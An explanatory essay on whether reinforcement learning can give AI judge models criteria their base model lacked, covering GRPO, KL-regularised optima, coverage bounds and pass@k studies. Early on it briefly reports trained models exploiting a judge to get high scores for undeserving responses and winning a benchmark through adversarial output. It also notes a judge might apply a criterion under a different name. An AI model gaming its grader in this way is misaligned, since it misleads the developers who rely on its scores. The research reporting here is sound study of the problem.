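# Can reinforcement learning teach AI judges evaluative criteria their base model lacked?

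## How an AI judge is trained with reinforcement learning

An AI judge, also called a grader, an evaluator or a generative reward model, is a language model that grades text from other language models. It reads a user's request and one or more responses, usually writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict, either a score or a choice of the better response. Many developers now train judges with reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces many outputs, a reward marks each one as good or bad, and an update makes outputs like the good ones more likely.

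That training usually raises the share of verdicts that agree with the labels. It is much less clear whether it can give a judge a criterion that the base model lacked. A criterion is a standard for judging responses, such as factual accuracy or keeping to a word limit, and the base model is the model just before RL. In most published work, the base model had already gone through instruction tuning, so it could follow requests and, with a suitable prompt, act as a rudimentary judge.

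AI judges exist mainly because they are fast. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a general move away from human evaluation, which is too slow to keep up with model development. Older automatic metrics compared a response with a reference answer, but *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that open-ended requests often have no reference answer.

Judges also supply the reward when developers train other models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes a typical arrangement in which rule-based checkers score logic and code, while a judge scores tasks with no checkable answer by comparing each response with a fixed reference. Faults in the judge can spread to the model being trained. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against a judge that did not write out its reasoning learned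 to get high scores from it for responses that did not merit them. Models trained against a reasoning judge scored well even under a stronger judge, but their high scores on a public benchmark came from an adversarial style of output.

A pairwise judge sees two responses to the same request and picks one. A pointwise judge sees a single response and gives it a number, often from 0 to 10. Comparing seems to be easier than scoring. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judge models compared descriptions of simulated landings more accurately than they scored them, partly because the stronger model clustered its scores at 0 and 9, which produced many ties. But comparing every pair takes many judgments (28 for eight responses), and comparison introduces position bias, where the verdict depends on which response comes first.

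### One training step

Suppose a user pastes in a letter from a landlord and asks for a summary in under 40 words. Response A has 36 words and gives the new rent and the date it starts. Response B has 70 words and adds the landlord's reasons and how to appeal. A human annotator prefers A because it stays within the user's limit. The training uses the annotator's label, "A", but not the reason for it.

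The judge now samples eight rollouts, each a complete output with its own reasoning and verdict. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ. Say that five of them pick A and three pick B:

| Rollouts | Reasoning | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Counts the words and finds B over the limit | A | 1 | +0.77 |
| 1 | Likes A's plainer tone | A | 1 | +0.77 |
| 2 | Likes the fuller summary | B | 0 | −1.29 |
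| 1 | Miscounts A as 43 words, treats both as too long, picks the fuller one | B | 0 | −1.29 |

The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. This is an outcome reward: nothing in the reasoning affects it. The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm behind most of these judges, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average. For rollout *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

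*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

With five correct rollouts out of eight the mean is 5/8 = 0.625. The standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. A correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29. The pushes balance, since five times 0.77 equals three times 1.29 up to rounding. (The exact values depend on which convention the software uses for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root gives +0.72 and −1.21.)

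A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer of the others are correct. If only one rollout in eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight had agreed with the label, or none had, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the example. For the same reason, the form of a judge's verdict affects how useful it is as a reward for training other models. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that answer true or false with judges that rate from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer groups with identical rewards in seven of eight settings, and better final models in 10 of 16 matched comparisons.

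Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the rollouts agree. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which would make the advantages here +0.375 and −0.625 but weaken the signal from a rare success on a hard question.

The algorithm then assigns each rollout's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that rollout. For each token, it divides the probability under the updated model by the probability under the model that sampled it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It adjusts the model's parameters to increase the total, which makes tokens from correct rollouts more likely and tokens from wrong ones less likely. Clipping and a KL penalty limit how much the model changes. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's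 probability further once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a token in a correct rollout from 0.10 increases the total only until the probability reaches 0.12. The KL penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference copy, usually the starting model.

In the landlord example, the update assigns credit to the reasoning rather crudely. The rollout that picked A for its tone gets the same credit as the four that counted words. The rollout that miscounted is penalized on all its tokens, including those that correctly brought up the word limit. Mentions of the limit are still reinforced on balance, because four rollouts push them up by 0.77 each and only one pushes them down, by 1.29, but they might not be with a different sample of rollouts.

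### J1 and JudgeLRM

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a judge without human labels. Their 22,000 training pairs came from 17,000 real user prompts and 5,000 maths problems. For each user prompt, a language model wrote a slightly different request and a good answer to it, and that answer became the losing response to the original prompt. For each maths problem, the losing response was one with a wrong final answer. Building the pairs this way shows which response should lose, and it also means that the losing responses mostly fail by standards any instruction-tuned model already has, namely answering the user's question and getting the maths right.

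The main J1 reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, with five rollouts per prompt. To counter position bias, J1 puts both orders of each pair in the same batch, and one version adds a consistency reward, given only when the judge is right in both orders. For the 8-billion-parameter model, on a benchmark of checkable answers, swapping the responses changed 44.1% of the base model's verdicts. Training on both orders reduced this to 36.8%, no better than training on one random order (36.7%). The consistency reward reduced it to 28.7%, while accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train pointwise judges, which score each response separately, and rewarded them when the scores ranked the two responses correctly. A pointwise judge cannot have position bias, but it can give both responses the same score.

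In another of their ablations, giving a negative reward instead of zero for wrong verdicts lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 61.8 to 60.4. But GRPO's normalisation turns rewards of +1 and −1 into the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. If the penalty was −1, the drop is probably variation between runs, and differences of a point or so between judge recipes are weak evidence that one is better.

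*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 100,000 training examples from an existing dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each of two responses from 1 to 10. The reward gives a judge 2 points for putting the responses in the right order and subtracts 1.5 for the wrong order. It adds up to 1 point for matching GPT-4's scores, 0.2 for separating the responses at least as widely as GPT-4 did, and 1 for correct formatting. If GPT-4 gave 8 and 5 and the judge gives 7 and 5, the total is 2 + 0.6 + 0 + 1 = 3.6 out of a possible 4.2.

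This reward does not address the order in which responses are presented, though the prompt tells the model to avoid order bias. The 7-billion-parameter model's consistency when the order was swapped still rose from 77.1% to 84.5%. Its bias toward the first response fell from 13.0% to 5.4%, while its bias toward the second stayed at about 10%.

| Judge | Measure | Base model | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
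| J1, Llama 8B | Average of five benchmarks | 48.3 | 61.9 |
| J1, Llama 70B | Average of five benchmarks | 64.3 | 75.0 |
| J1, Qwen 32B (pairwise and pointwise) | Average of five benchmarks | 77.3 | 80.8 |
| JudgeLRM, Qwen 3B | F1 against human labels | 51.6 | 72.1 |
| JudgeLRM, Qwen 7B | F1 against human labels | 59.8 | 75.1 |

(F1 combines how often a model is right when it gives a certain verdict with how many of the cases deserving that verdict it finds.) These gains are large, but a good part of the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement seems to come from how the models handle ties. When Chen and colleagues removed ties from the human-labelled test, that improvement shrank from 15 points to 9.

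Both recipes apply RL directly to the base model, so comparing scores before and after training gives a fairly clear measure of RL's effect. Think-J trains its model by imitation first. Its Llama model scored 68.8 on the benchmark RewardBench with a direct prompt, 76.5 after imitating 707 reasoning traces from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and 84.1 after further training on preference data, so about half the gain came before the reward-driven stage. Later work has mostly changed individual parts of the training loop. Xu and colleagues changed GRPO itself to resist position bias, and *JudgePanel* (2026) uses several rewards and normalises each one separately before adding them up.

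### Choosing a criterion and applying it

Two of the wrong rollouts in the landlord example never considered the word limit, and a third considered it but miscounted. All three picked B, but the faults need different remedies. More careful checking would address the miscount, but it could still leave the other two rollouts picking B because they never considered the limit.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, distinguish between any judge's criterion choice, which is the standards it invokes and how it weighs them, and its criterion application, which is how rigorously it checks a response by those standards. In maths and code the decisive standard is obvious, so application decides most verdicts, whereas in chat or creative writing the choice of standard alone can decide the verdict. Hong and colleagues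 call outcome-rewarded RL the dominant way to train judges, but argue that it guides criterion choice only indirectly, through the verdicts that the choice produces.

The headline gains of J1 and JudgeLRM don't separate a change in the criteria a judge uses from an improvement in applying them. On one J1 benchmark, the judge has to verify several constraints at once, for example that a summary is one sentence, has under 15 words and contains the word "stuff". Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 30.2% to 48.3%, but the score doesn't show whether the model began to attend to constraints it used to skip or became better at counting. The prompts also make it harder to tell which criteria came from training. Whitehouse and colleagues list generating criteria among the strategies their J1 judge develops, but their training prompt already asks for them. The JudgeLRM prompt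 names four criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

### Four ways to lack a criterion

A base model can "lack" a criterion in at least four senses, and the answer to the title question may differ among them.

A judge may rarely use a criterion that it is able to apply. For example, it might check whether a cited book exists when the prompt tells it to, but otherwise do so in only one rollout out of 200. Hong and colleagues give a real example of this tendency. When a model with no judge training named one of its criteria for a story-writing task, it put a probability of 0.83 on "Originality", although the human annotator's explanation had stressed factually verifiable details.

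The judge may give the criterion too little weight. Such a judge always counts the words correctly and notes that the 70-word summary exceeds the tenant's limit. It still picks that summary because it is more complete, so better counting would not change its choice.

A judge may also have the skills a criterion requires without combining them. Suppose a judge is comparing one-day sightseeing plans. It can read opening hours or add up travel times when prompted, but it never uses the two together to check whether a person could complete the plan in a day, so it picks a lively but impossible itinerary.

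Or the model may not know the criterion at all. Suppose a hospital decides this year that every discharge letter must open with the name of one contact nurse. The rule appears nowhere in the model's training data, and a letter that breaks it looks good by every ordinary standard. The hospital's staff would follow the rule when labeling letters, but their labels wouldn't include the rule itself.

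## What reward can reinforce and what it cannot

The contact-nurse rule is hard for RL to teach because the judge trains on outputs it samples itself. A reward can make applying the rule more common only after some rollout has applied it. Some researchers conclude that RL only reweights, meaning that it changes how likely the base model's possible outputs are but adds no new ones. For one idealised kind of training, this follows from a short formula.

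### The optimum under a KL penalty

The idealised training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model. For each prompt, exactly one distribution achieves the maximum:

*q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

Here *x* is the prompt (for a judge, the user's request and the two responses) and *y* is a complete rollout. The base model produces *y* with probability *p*₀, and the trained model with probability *q*. *R* is the reward, β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *q* is optimal because the quantity to maximise equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between the chosen distribution and *q*, which has its minimum, zero, when the two are identical.

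If *p*₀ is zero, *q* is zero too, however large the reward. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that with rewards of 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct rollout by the same factor. In the landlord example, suppose the base model's true probabilities match the eight rollouts, so it picks A 62.5% of the time, and β is 0.5. Training then raises the share of correct verdicts to 92.5%. Rollouts that count words go from 50% to 74% and rollouts that pick A for its tone go from 12.5% to 18.5%, so the ratio between them stays at four to one.

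Suppose the judge checks whether a cited book exists in only 1 rollout in 1,000. Suppose also that the response with the invented book is more polished, so every rollout that skips the check picks it and gets no reward. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows that a rare output overtakes a common one when its extra reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of the odds against it. Here the odds are 999 to 1, with a logarithm of 6.9, and the extra reward is 1, so checking becomes more common than skipping it once β falls below about 0.145. The judge checks in only 13% of rollouts at β = 0.2, but in 96% at β = 0.1. A judge can therefore appear to have learned a new criterion when training has only made a rare habit common.

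### Groups that teach nothing

The formula describes where training would end with unlimited samples. In practice, GRPO uses a few rollouts at a time, and when every rollout in a group fails, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. (Strictly, the calculation divides zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* notes that standard software sets the result to zero.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these zero-advantage groups and observes that the problems furthest beyond a model's ability are the most likely to produce them. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe, discards such groups and samples other prompts until the batch is full. This makes each batch more useful, but the model still learns nothing from prompts on which every rollout failed.

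If the judge makes the book check in one rollout per 1,000, a group of eight has about a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.999⁸) of including the check at least once. If that rate stayed the same, about 80 groups in 10,000 would include it, and the other 9,920 would teach the judge nothing. In each of the 80, the lone successful rollout would get a large advantage. One pass over J1's 22,000 training pairs, with five rollouts each, produces 110,000 rollouts. A criterion used once in 1,000 rollouts would turn up about 110 times, and one used once in a million would probably not turn up at all.

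Pairwise judging complicates this, because a judge can be right by luck. Suppose rollouts without the check pick the right response half the time. Nearly every group then contains both rewards, so few groups have zero advantage, but most of the reinforced rollouts don't include the check. On any one prompt, even the ideal optimum can at most double the check's frequency, from 0.1% to 0.2%, because lucky guesses are multiplied by the same factor. The check stands out only over many prompts, because its advantage is about +0.9 each time it appears, while the advantages of right and wrong guesses average out to roughly zero.

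### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu's May 2026 position paper, which reports no experiments, uses the formula above to define a set of terms. They call their account a free-energy account because the objective has the same form as a quantity in physics that trades energy against entropy, with low energy standing for high reward. Their main concept is accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce with a finite budget for sampling and search. They use "elicitation" to mean making behaviours in that set more reliable and "creation" to mean enlarging the set.

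Li and Liu describe four regimes. Some behaviours are already common, and training only stabilises them. Others are rare but appear with enough sampling, and making them common is called tail reweighting. A third group lies behind barriers, where the model must get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps before it gets any reward. The rest are unsupported, and need new information or a different learning process. The book check is in the second group. The judge that never combines opening hours with travel times may face a barrier, and the nurse rule is close to unsupported. A judge that always notices the word limit but gives it too little weight fits less neatly, because the criterion is already in every rollout and only a verdict that follows it is rare.

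Tail reweighting can produce large benchmark gains, so it is easy to mistake for creating a new behaviour. Li and Liu's test is to sample the base model many more times and check whether it already produces the behaviour. They also think RL should be compared with supervised training on reward-selected samples, because ordinary demonstrations may leave out the rare successes.

When the test is applied to judges, it has to look for the criterion in their reasoning, because any judge that sometimes guesses will produce the right verdict within a few samples. The result also depends on the number of samples. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 5,000 will usually look new after 100 samples but not after 50,000, and Li and Liu accept that accessible support has no single correct measurement. Even a long run of failures doesn't rule a behaviour out. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero successes in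 8,192 independent samples only puts the success rate below about 1 in 2,700, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the behaviour would still appear in about 29 of every 10,000 groups of eight samples.

### Coverage and the cost of searching

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) tries to quantify how much a weak base model hinders reinforcement learning. It defines a coverage coefficient as the largest factor by which the optimal model raises the probability of any response over the base model. This is roughly the number of samples one must draw from the base model to get a good response by chance. For the book check at β = 0.1, it is about 957.

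They prove that an algorithm that can only sample from the model needs more samples as this coefficient grows, unless it tests a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. Their proof uses a case where only one of many responses is good and the learner doesn't know which. The learner can sample from the base model until that response appears, or it can search for model parameters that make the response likely. The search takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of dimensions.

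The same paper also shows that algorithms that deliberately search for informative responses can learn from a modest number of rewards even when coverage is poor, though they may need an impractical amount of computation. Standard methods such as PPO don't explore in this way. They sample from the current model until a response happens to succeed, so when coverage is poor they need more rewards as well as more computation.

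*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the family of algorithms that includes GRPO. If the base model gives the correct response a probability α, the number of rewards needed grows roughly as 1/α. If the base model does no better than picking tokens at random, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Rewarding each correct token removes this exponential growth. With ten possible tokens and a response ten tokens long, the worst case falls from on the order of 10 billion rewards to about 100.

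These are worst-case results for simplified models that train only a final layer on top of fixed features. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that coverage is necessary and sufficient for picking the best of many samples, but say only that some form of it is "thought to be necessary" for methods like GRPO. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also assume that each prompt has a single correct response. A judge has an easier task because it can word a check of the book in thousands of ways, and rewarding any of them may make the others more likely.

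### Where the reweighting argument falls short

The strict version of the argument, that an output with probability zero stays at zero, hardly ever applies. A language model uses a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities, and softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite rollout is therefore possible, including one that guesses the nurse rule, unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that training can raise the probability of a correct output from a level too low for anyone to have seen it. The argument is still strong if it is about the number of rollouts needed, because an output that appears once in a trillion rollouts is too rare to wait for.

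The formula also does not describe real training very well. It treats each prompt separately, which would mean that the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts could never fall on any question. Wu and colleagues found that trained models can no longer solve some questions the base model could. Updates on one prompt change the model's behaviour on others, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. *DAPO* also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the formula no longer gives a single optimum.

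Because tasks share parameters, training on one can improve performance on another as well as harm it. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and rewarded only the exact answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on five-digit numbers stayed at zero accuracy for all 1,000 steps. When trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers, it passed 90% within 100 steps and also improved on neighbouring lengths. When the training set mixed lengths in small steps, such as every length from three to nine digits, accuracy began to rise on each longer length soon after it rose on the one before. When the gaps between lengths were large, progress stalled for long periods and accuracy on the longest training problems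 stayed at zero.

Their theory explains this by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. If each step goes right half the time, a ten-step solution succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 80%, the same solution succeeds about once in nine attempts, and a group of eight attempts, which used to give the model nothing to learn from, usually contains a success. So sampling from the base model can badly underestimate what the same model will be able to solve halfway through training.

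Small shifts also add up on a single criterion. *DAPO* notes that clipping holds back rare tokens the most, but even with the usual clipping range of 0.2, 35 successive increases of 20% would raise the probability of a token that begins the book check from 0.001 to more than one half. The process also speeds up as the check becomes more common, because more groups contain it. About 8% of groups of eight do when the check appears in 1% of responses, and 57% do when it appears in 10%.

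This is good evidence against the view that early samples limit what a model can learn, but the evidence is much stronger for some kinds of new criteria than for others. The theory assumes that the model already performs each single step correctly and only has to learn to chain them. The sightseeing judge's task is similar, since it could learn from plans with one closed museum, then two tight connections, and eventually a full day. It's hard to see what easier problem would lead a judge to the nurse rule, which is an arbitrary fact about one hospital.

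### Learning from the same labels without sampling

A label for a pair of responses has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Sampling eight rollouts doesn't add information, because the label and the eight verdicts determine all eight rewards. J1's 22,000 pairs therefore supply at most 22,000 bits, which is less than three kilobytes, or about a page of plain text. A reward that almost always comes out the same carries far less than one bit on average, about 0.011 bits at a success rate of 1 in 1,000.

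Still, a few dozen well-chosen, labeled pairs of discharge letters could in principle single out the nurse rule, since picking one rule out of a million candidates takes about 20 bits. But a judge that has to reason its way to the rule learns only about the ideas its rollouts happen to try. Foster and colleagues found this gap between the rewards a learner needs and the search it has to do.

A scalar reward model avoids much of that search. It is a language model with an output layer that gives each response a single score instead of writing text. Supervised training compares the scores of the two letters, then raises the preferred letter's score and lowers the other's, with larger changes when the model has the order badly wrong. If the preferred letters keep opening with a nurse's name, and the model's internal features register that, the output layer can learn to give it weight without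 the model having to put the rule into words. The model may instead learn to reward something else the preferred letters share, such as a new template, and it produces no written reasoning in which anyone could spot the mistake.

The advantage comes more from the judge not having to write than from supervised training itself. If a judge outputs only "A" or "B", a reward of 0 identifies the right answer as surely as a reward of 1. Basic RL raises *p*, the probability of a correct verdict, while supervised training raises log *p*, so the average RL update is *p* times the supervised one. The RL update is half as strong when *p* is 0.5, which is a small handicap, but a thousandth as strong when *p* is 0.001.

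When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the reasoning usually determines the verdict. Most of the learning therefore has to happen in the reasoning, where a missing criterion must first appear by chance. But the judge might still learn to apply the criterion while calling it something else. Suppose the reward favours letters that include the nurse's name. Given a pair in which only one letter does, some rollouts call that letter "clearer" and others call the other letter clearer. The rollouts that favour the letter with the nurse's name earn more reward, so over many pairs the judge could learn to find such letters clearer without ever mentioning a nurse.

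## Evidence from mathematics, code and agents on new abilities

Most experiments on whether RL creates new abilities use maths, code or search tasks instead of judging. Researchers call training on these tasks RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because an automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in these tasks than in pairwise judging, because it is hard to guess the answer to a competition maths problem and harder still to write a program that passes every test by accident.

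### Pass@k and crossing curves

The usual measure of new abilities is pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of *k* sampled attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 2% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is about 99%.

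To estimate pass@k, researchers draw *n* samples per problem, count the *c* correct ones and compute 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The result is the probability that *k* samples chosen at random from the *n* include at least one correct one.

Suppose a base model attempts 100 problems. On each attempt, it has a 20% chance of solving each of the first 50, a 2% chance of solving each of the next 30, and no realistic chance of solving the last 20. RL raises the 20% to 80% but lowers the 2% to 0.1%. Pass@1 then rises from about 11% to 40%, while pass@256 falls from about 80% to 57%. Plotted against *k*, the trained model's pass@*k* curve starts above the base model's and ends below it.

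Such a crossing can occur even when RL has taught the model to solve new problems, because the curves show only the total share of problems solved. If the same training had also given the model a 5% chance per attempt on 5 of the last 20 problems, pass@256 would be about 62%, and the curves would still cross. Researchers nonetheless usually read a crossing as a sign that RL has only reweighted the base model's solutions.

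### The study that opened the dispute

The dispute began in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models overtook their RL-trained versions in maths, code and visual reasoning when given enough attempts per problem. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were ahead with one attempt (*k* = 1), but the base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128.

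The problem-by-problem results also show little sign of new abilities. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a hard American school math competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed and failed on four that the base model had solved.

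Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model was reaching right answers by chance. They read the reasoning behind its rarest correct answers on a set of school maths problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. Their broader claim, that every line of reasoning the trained models use already exists in the base model, has much weaker support, because they measured how likely the base model was to generate the trained model's solutions for only two problems.

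They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it at several points:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

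Accuracy on the test problems rose mostly in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell mostly after that. Five other RL algorithms in the same experiment left pass@256 between 67.0 and 69.7, so a short run changed it very little. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k at high *k*. Making the trained model's sampling as random as the base model's did not close the gap between them.

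By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every *k*. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model new patterns of reasoning and that current RL does not. But a teacher's worked solutions give a model far more information than right-or-wrong rewards do.

### Falling totals and overtraining

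The late losses in that table suggest that the model had trained for too long. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) develops this explanation, starting from how much pass@k can still improve on a given problem. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, a small increase in *p* raises pass@k by *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. At *k* = 256, the multiplier is 256 when *p* is zero, about 20 when *p* is 1%, and practically zero when *p* is 12.5%.

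Once a model solves a problem in one rollout out of eight, more training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can hardly raise pass@256. GRPO still updates on such problems, and this concentrates probability on the correct solutions the model samples most. The problems that could still raise pass@256 are mostly those where all eight rollouts fail, and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups. Pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model is learning to solve some new problems.

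Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 epochs, or complete passes through 7,500 problems. On three benchmarks outside the training data, the base model had failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once. After 20 epochs, it solved 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

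Most of the 70 newly solved problems could be sampling noise. If a problem's success rate has not changed and one of 512 attempts is correct, that attempt is as likely to be in the second 256 as in the first. Only 27 of the 70 had two or more correct answers, and only three had five or more, the point at which the probability of all of them landing in the second 256 by chance falls to about 3%. After 20 epochs there were again three gains that strong, against 32 equally strong losses. Sampling noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the losses are clearly real, but the evidence for gains in this comparison rests on a few problems.

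An intervention by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would not have updated the model on these problems, so they gave every failed rollout a negative reward. This makes the wrong answers the model samples most often less likely and all other answers more likely, including any correct ones it hasn't yet sampled.

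The researchers then built a less extreme method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. Its pass@256 matched or slightly exceeded the base model's on three benchmarks and rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, while GRPO's fell on all four. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise is three problems, and each method had a single training run. The experiment shows fairly convincingly that training need not reduce coverage, but gives much weaker evidence that it can expand coverage beyond the base model's.

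A base model may be able to solve a problem even when all eight attempts in a group fail. If it has a 90% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will still fail eight times in a row about 93% of the time. Training on these groups may therefore raise pass@256 by making rare solutions more common, which Li and Liu call tail reweighting.

### A trillion-parameter model and a teacher-led curriculum

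In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger base model, with a trillion parameters, without human-written solutions. Early in training, pass@1024 on maths problems rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase, and suggest that both sides of the dispute are right about different stages of training.

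This is evidence that RL can increase coverage, at least for a while. But some of the early rise may have come from the model learning to write out its work and finish in the required format, which would help it solve more problems without adding to its mathematical knowledge. At first the model rarely wrote step-by-step solutions, the reward covered the format of an answer as well as its correctness, and the limit on response length grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens over the first stage of training.

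Tang and colleagues describe the new patterns as dormant abilities and call the model's pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" on what RL can achieve, so they do not claim that the model discovered anything outside its pretraining either. They say a larger model does better partly because it has more knowledge to draw on. The trillion-parameter model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model reached 72% after 5,200.

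Cai and colleagues tried to make problems that were too hard for a model usable for RL. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 attempts per training problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They picked between 20 and 43 problems near or just past that limit, fine-tuned the model on solutions written by a teacher model, and then applied ordinary GRPO.

Across five models and three maths benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models failed on 538 problems, and the curriculum made 226 of these solvable. The base models solved another 38 problems that the models trained with the curriculum did not.

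These are the largest gains in coverage of any experiment in this debate, but they did not come from RL alone. The comparison includes no model that learned from the teacher's solutions without RL, so it can't show how much RL and the solutions each contributed. The solutions probably taught a general way of working rather than the particular techniques for 226 other problems. There were only a few dozen of them, and the teacher's instructions asked for a check halfway through and at least one alternative approach.

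Some of the starting scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 17.7% for the Qwen2.5 7B base model on a benchmark where Yue and colleagues measured 34.5%. Cai and colleagues also report 15.2% for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which should solve most of these problems easily. The test may have cut off long answers or failed to recognise their format, so part of the improvement could come from shorter or correctly formatted answers.

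### Agents that search

Unlike a maths model, which produces its whole answer in one go, an agent can search and read the results before choosing its next search. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", it has to find the director's name before looking up their nationality. If an agent can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help much with such questions.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts with at most *T* rounds of interaction in each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 200 questions that each needed two searches. They then gave the base and trained models 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions of three kinds, with up to five rounds where search was available:

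| Test questions | Solved by base model | Solved after RL | Gained | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, no search, not in the training | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the pattern was the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. The base model was slightly ahead on a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the trained model overtook it at around four attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL has expanded what the agent can do on tasks that require chained searches.

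The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The independent searches show the same gain, so the effect isn't specific to chaining. A base model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time will fail 64 times in a row in about half of all tests. Zhai and colleagues themselves attribute the change to RL reweighting existing search strategies, favouring those that lead to correct reasoning later.

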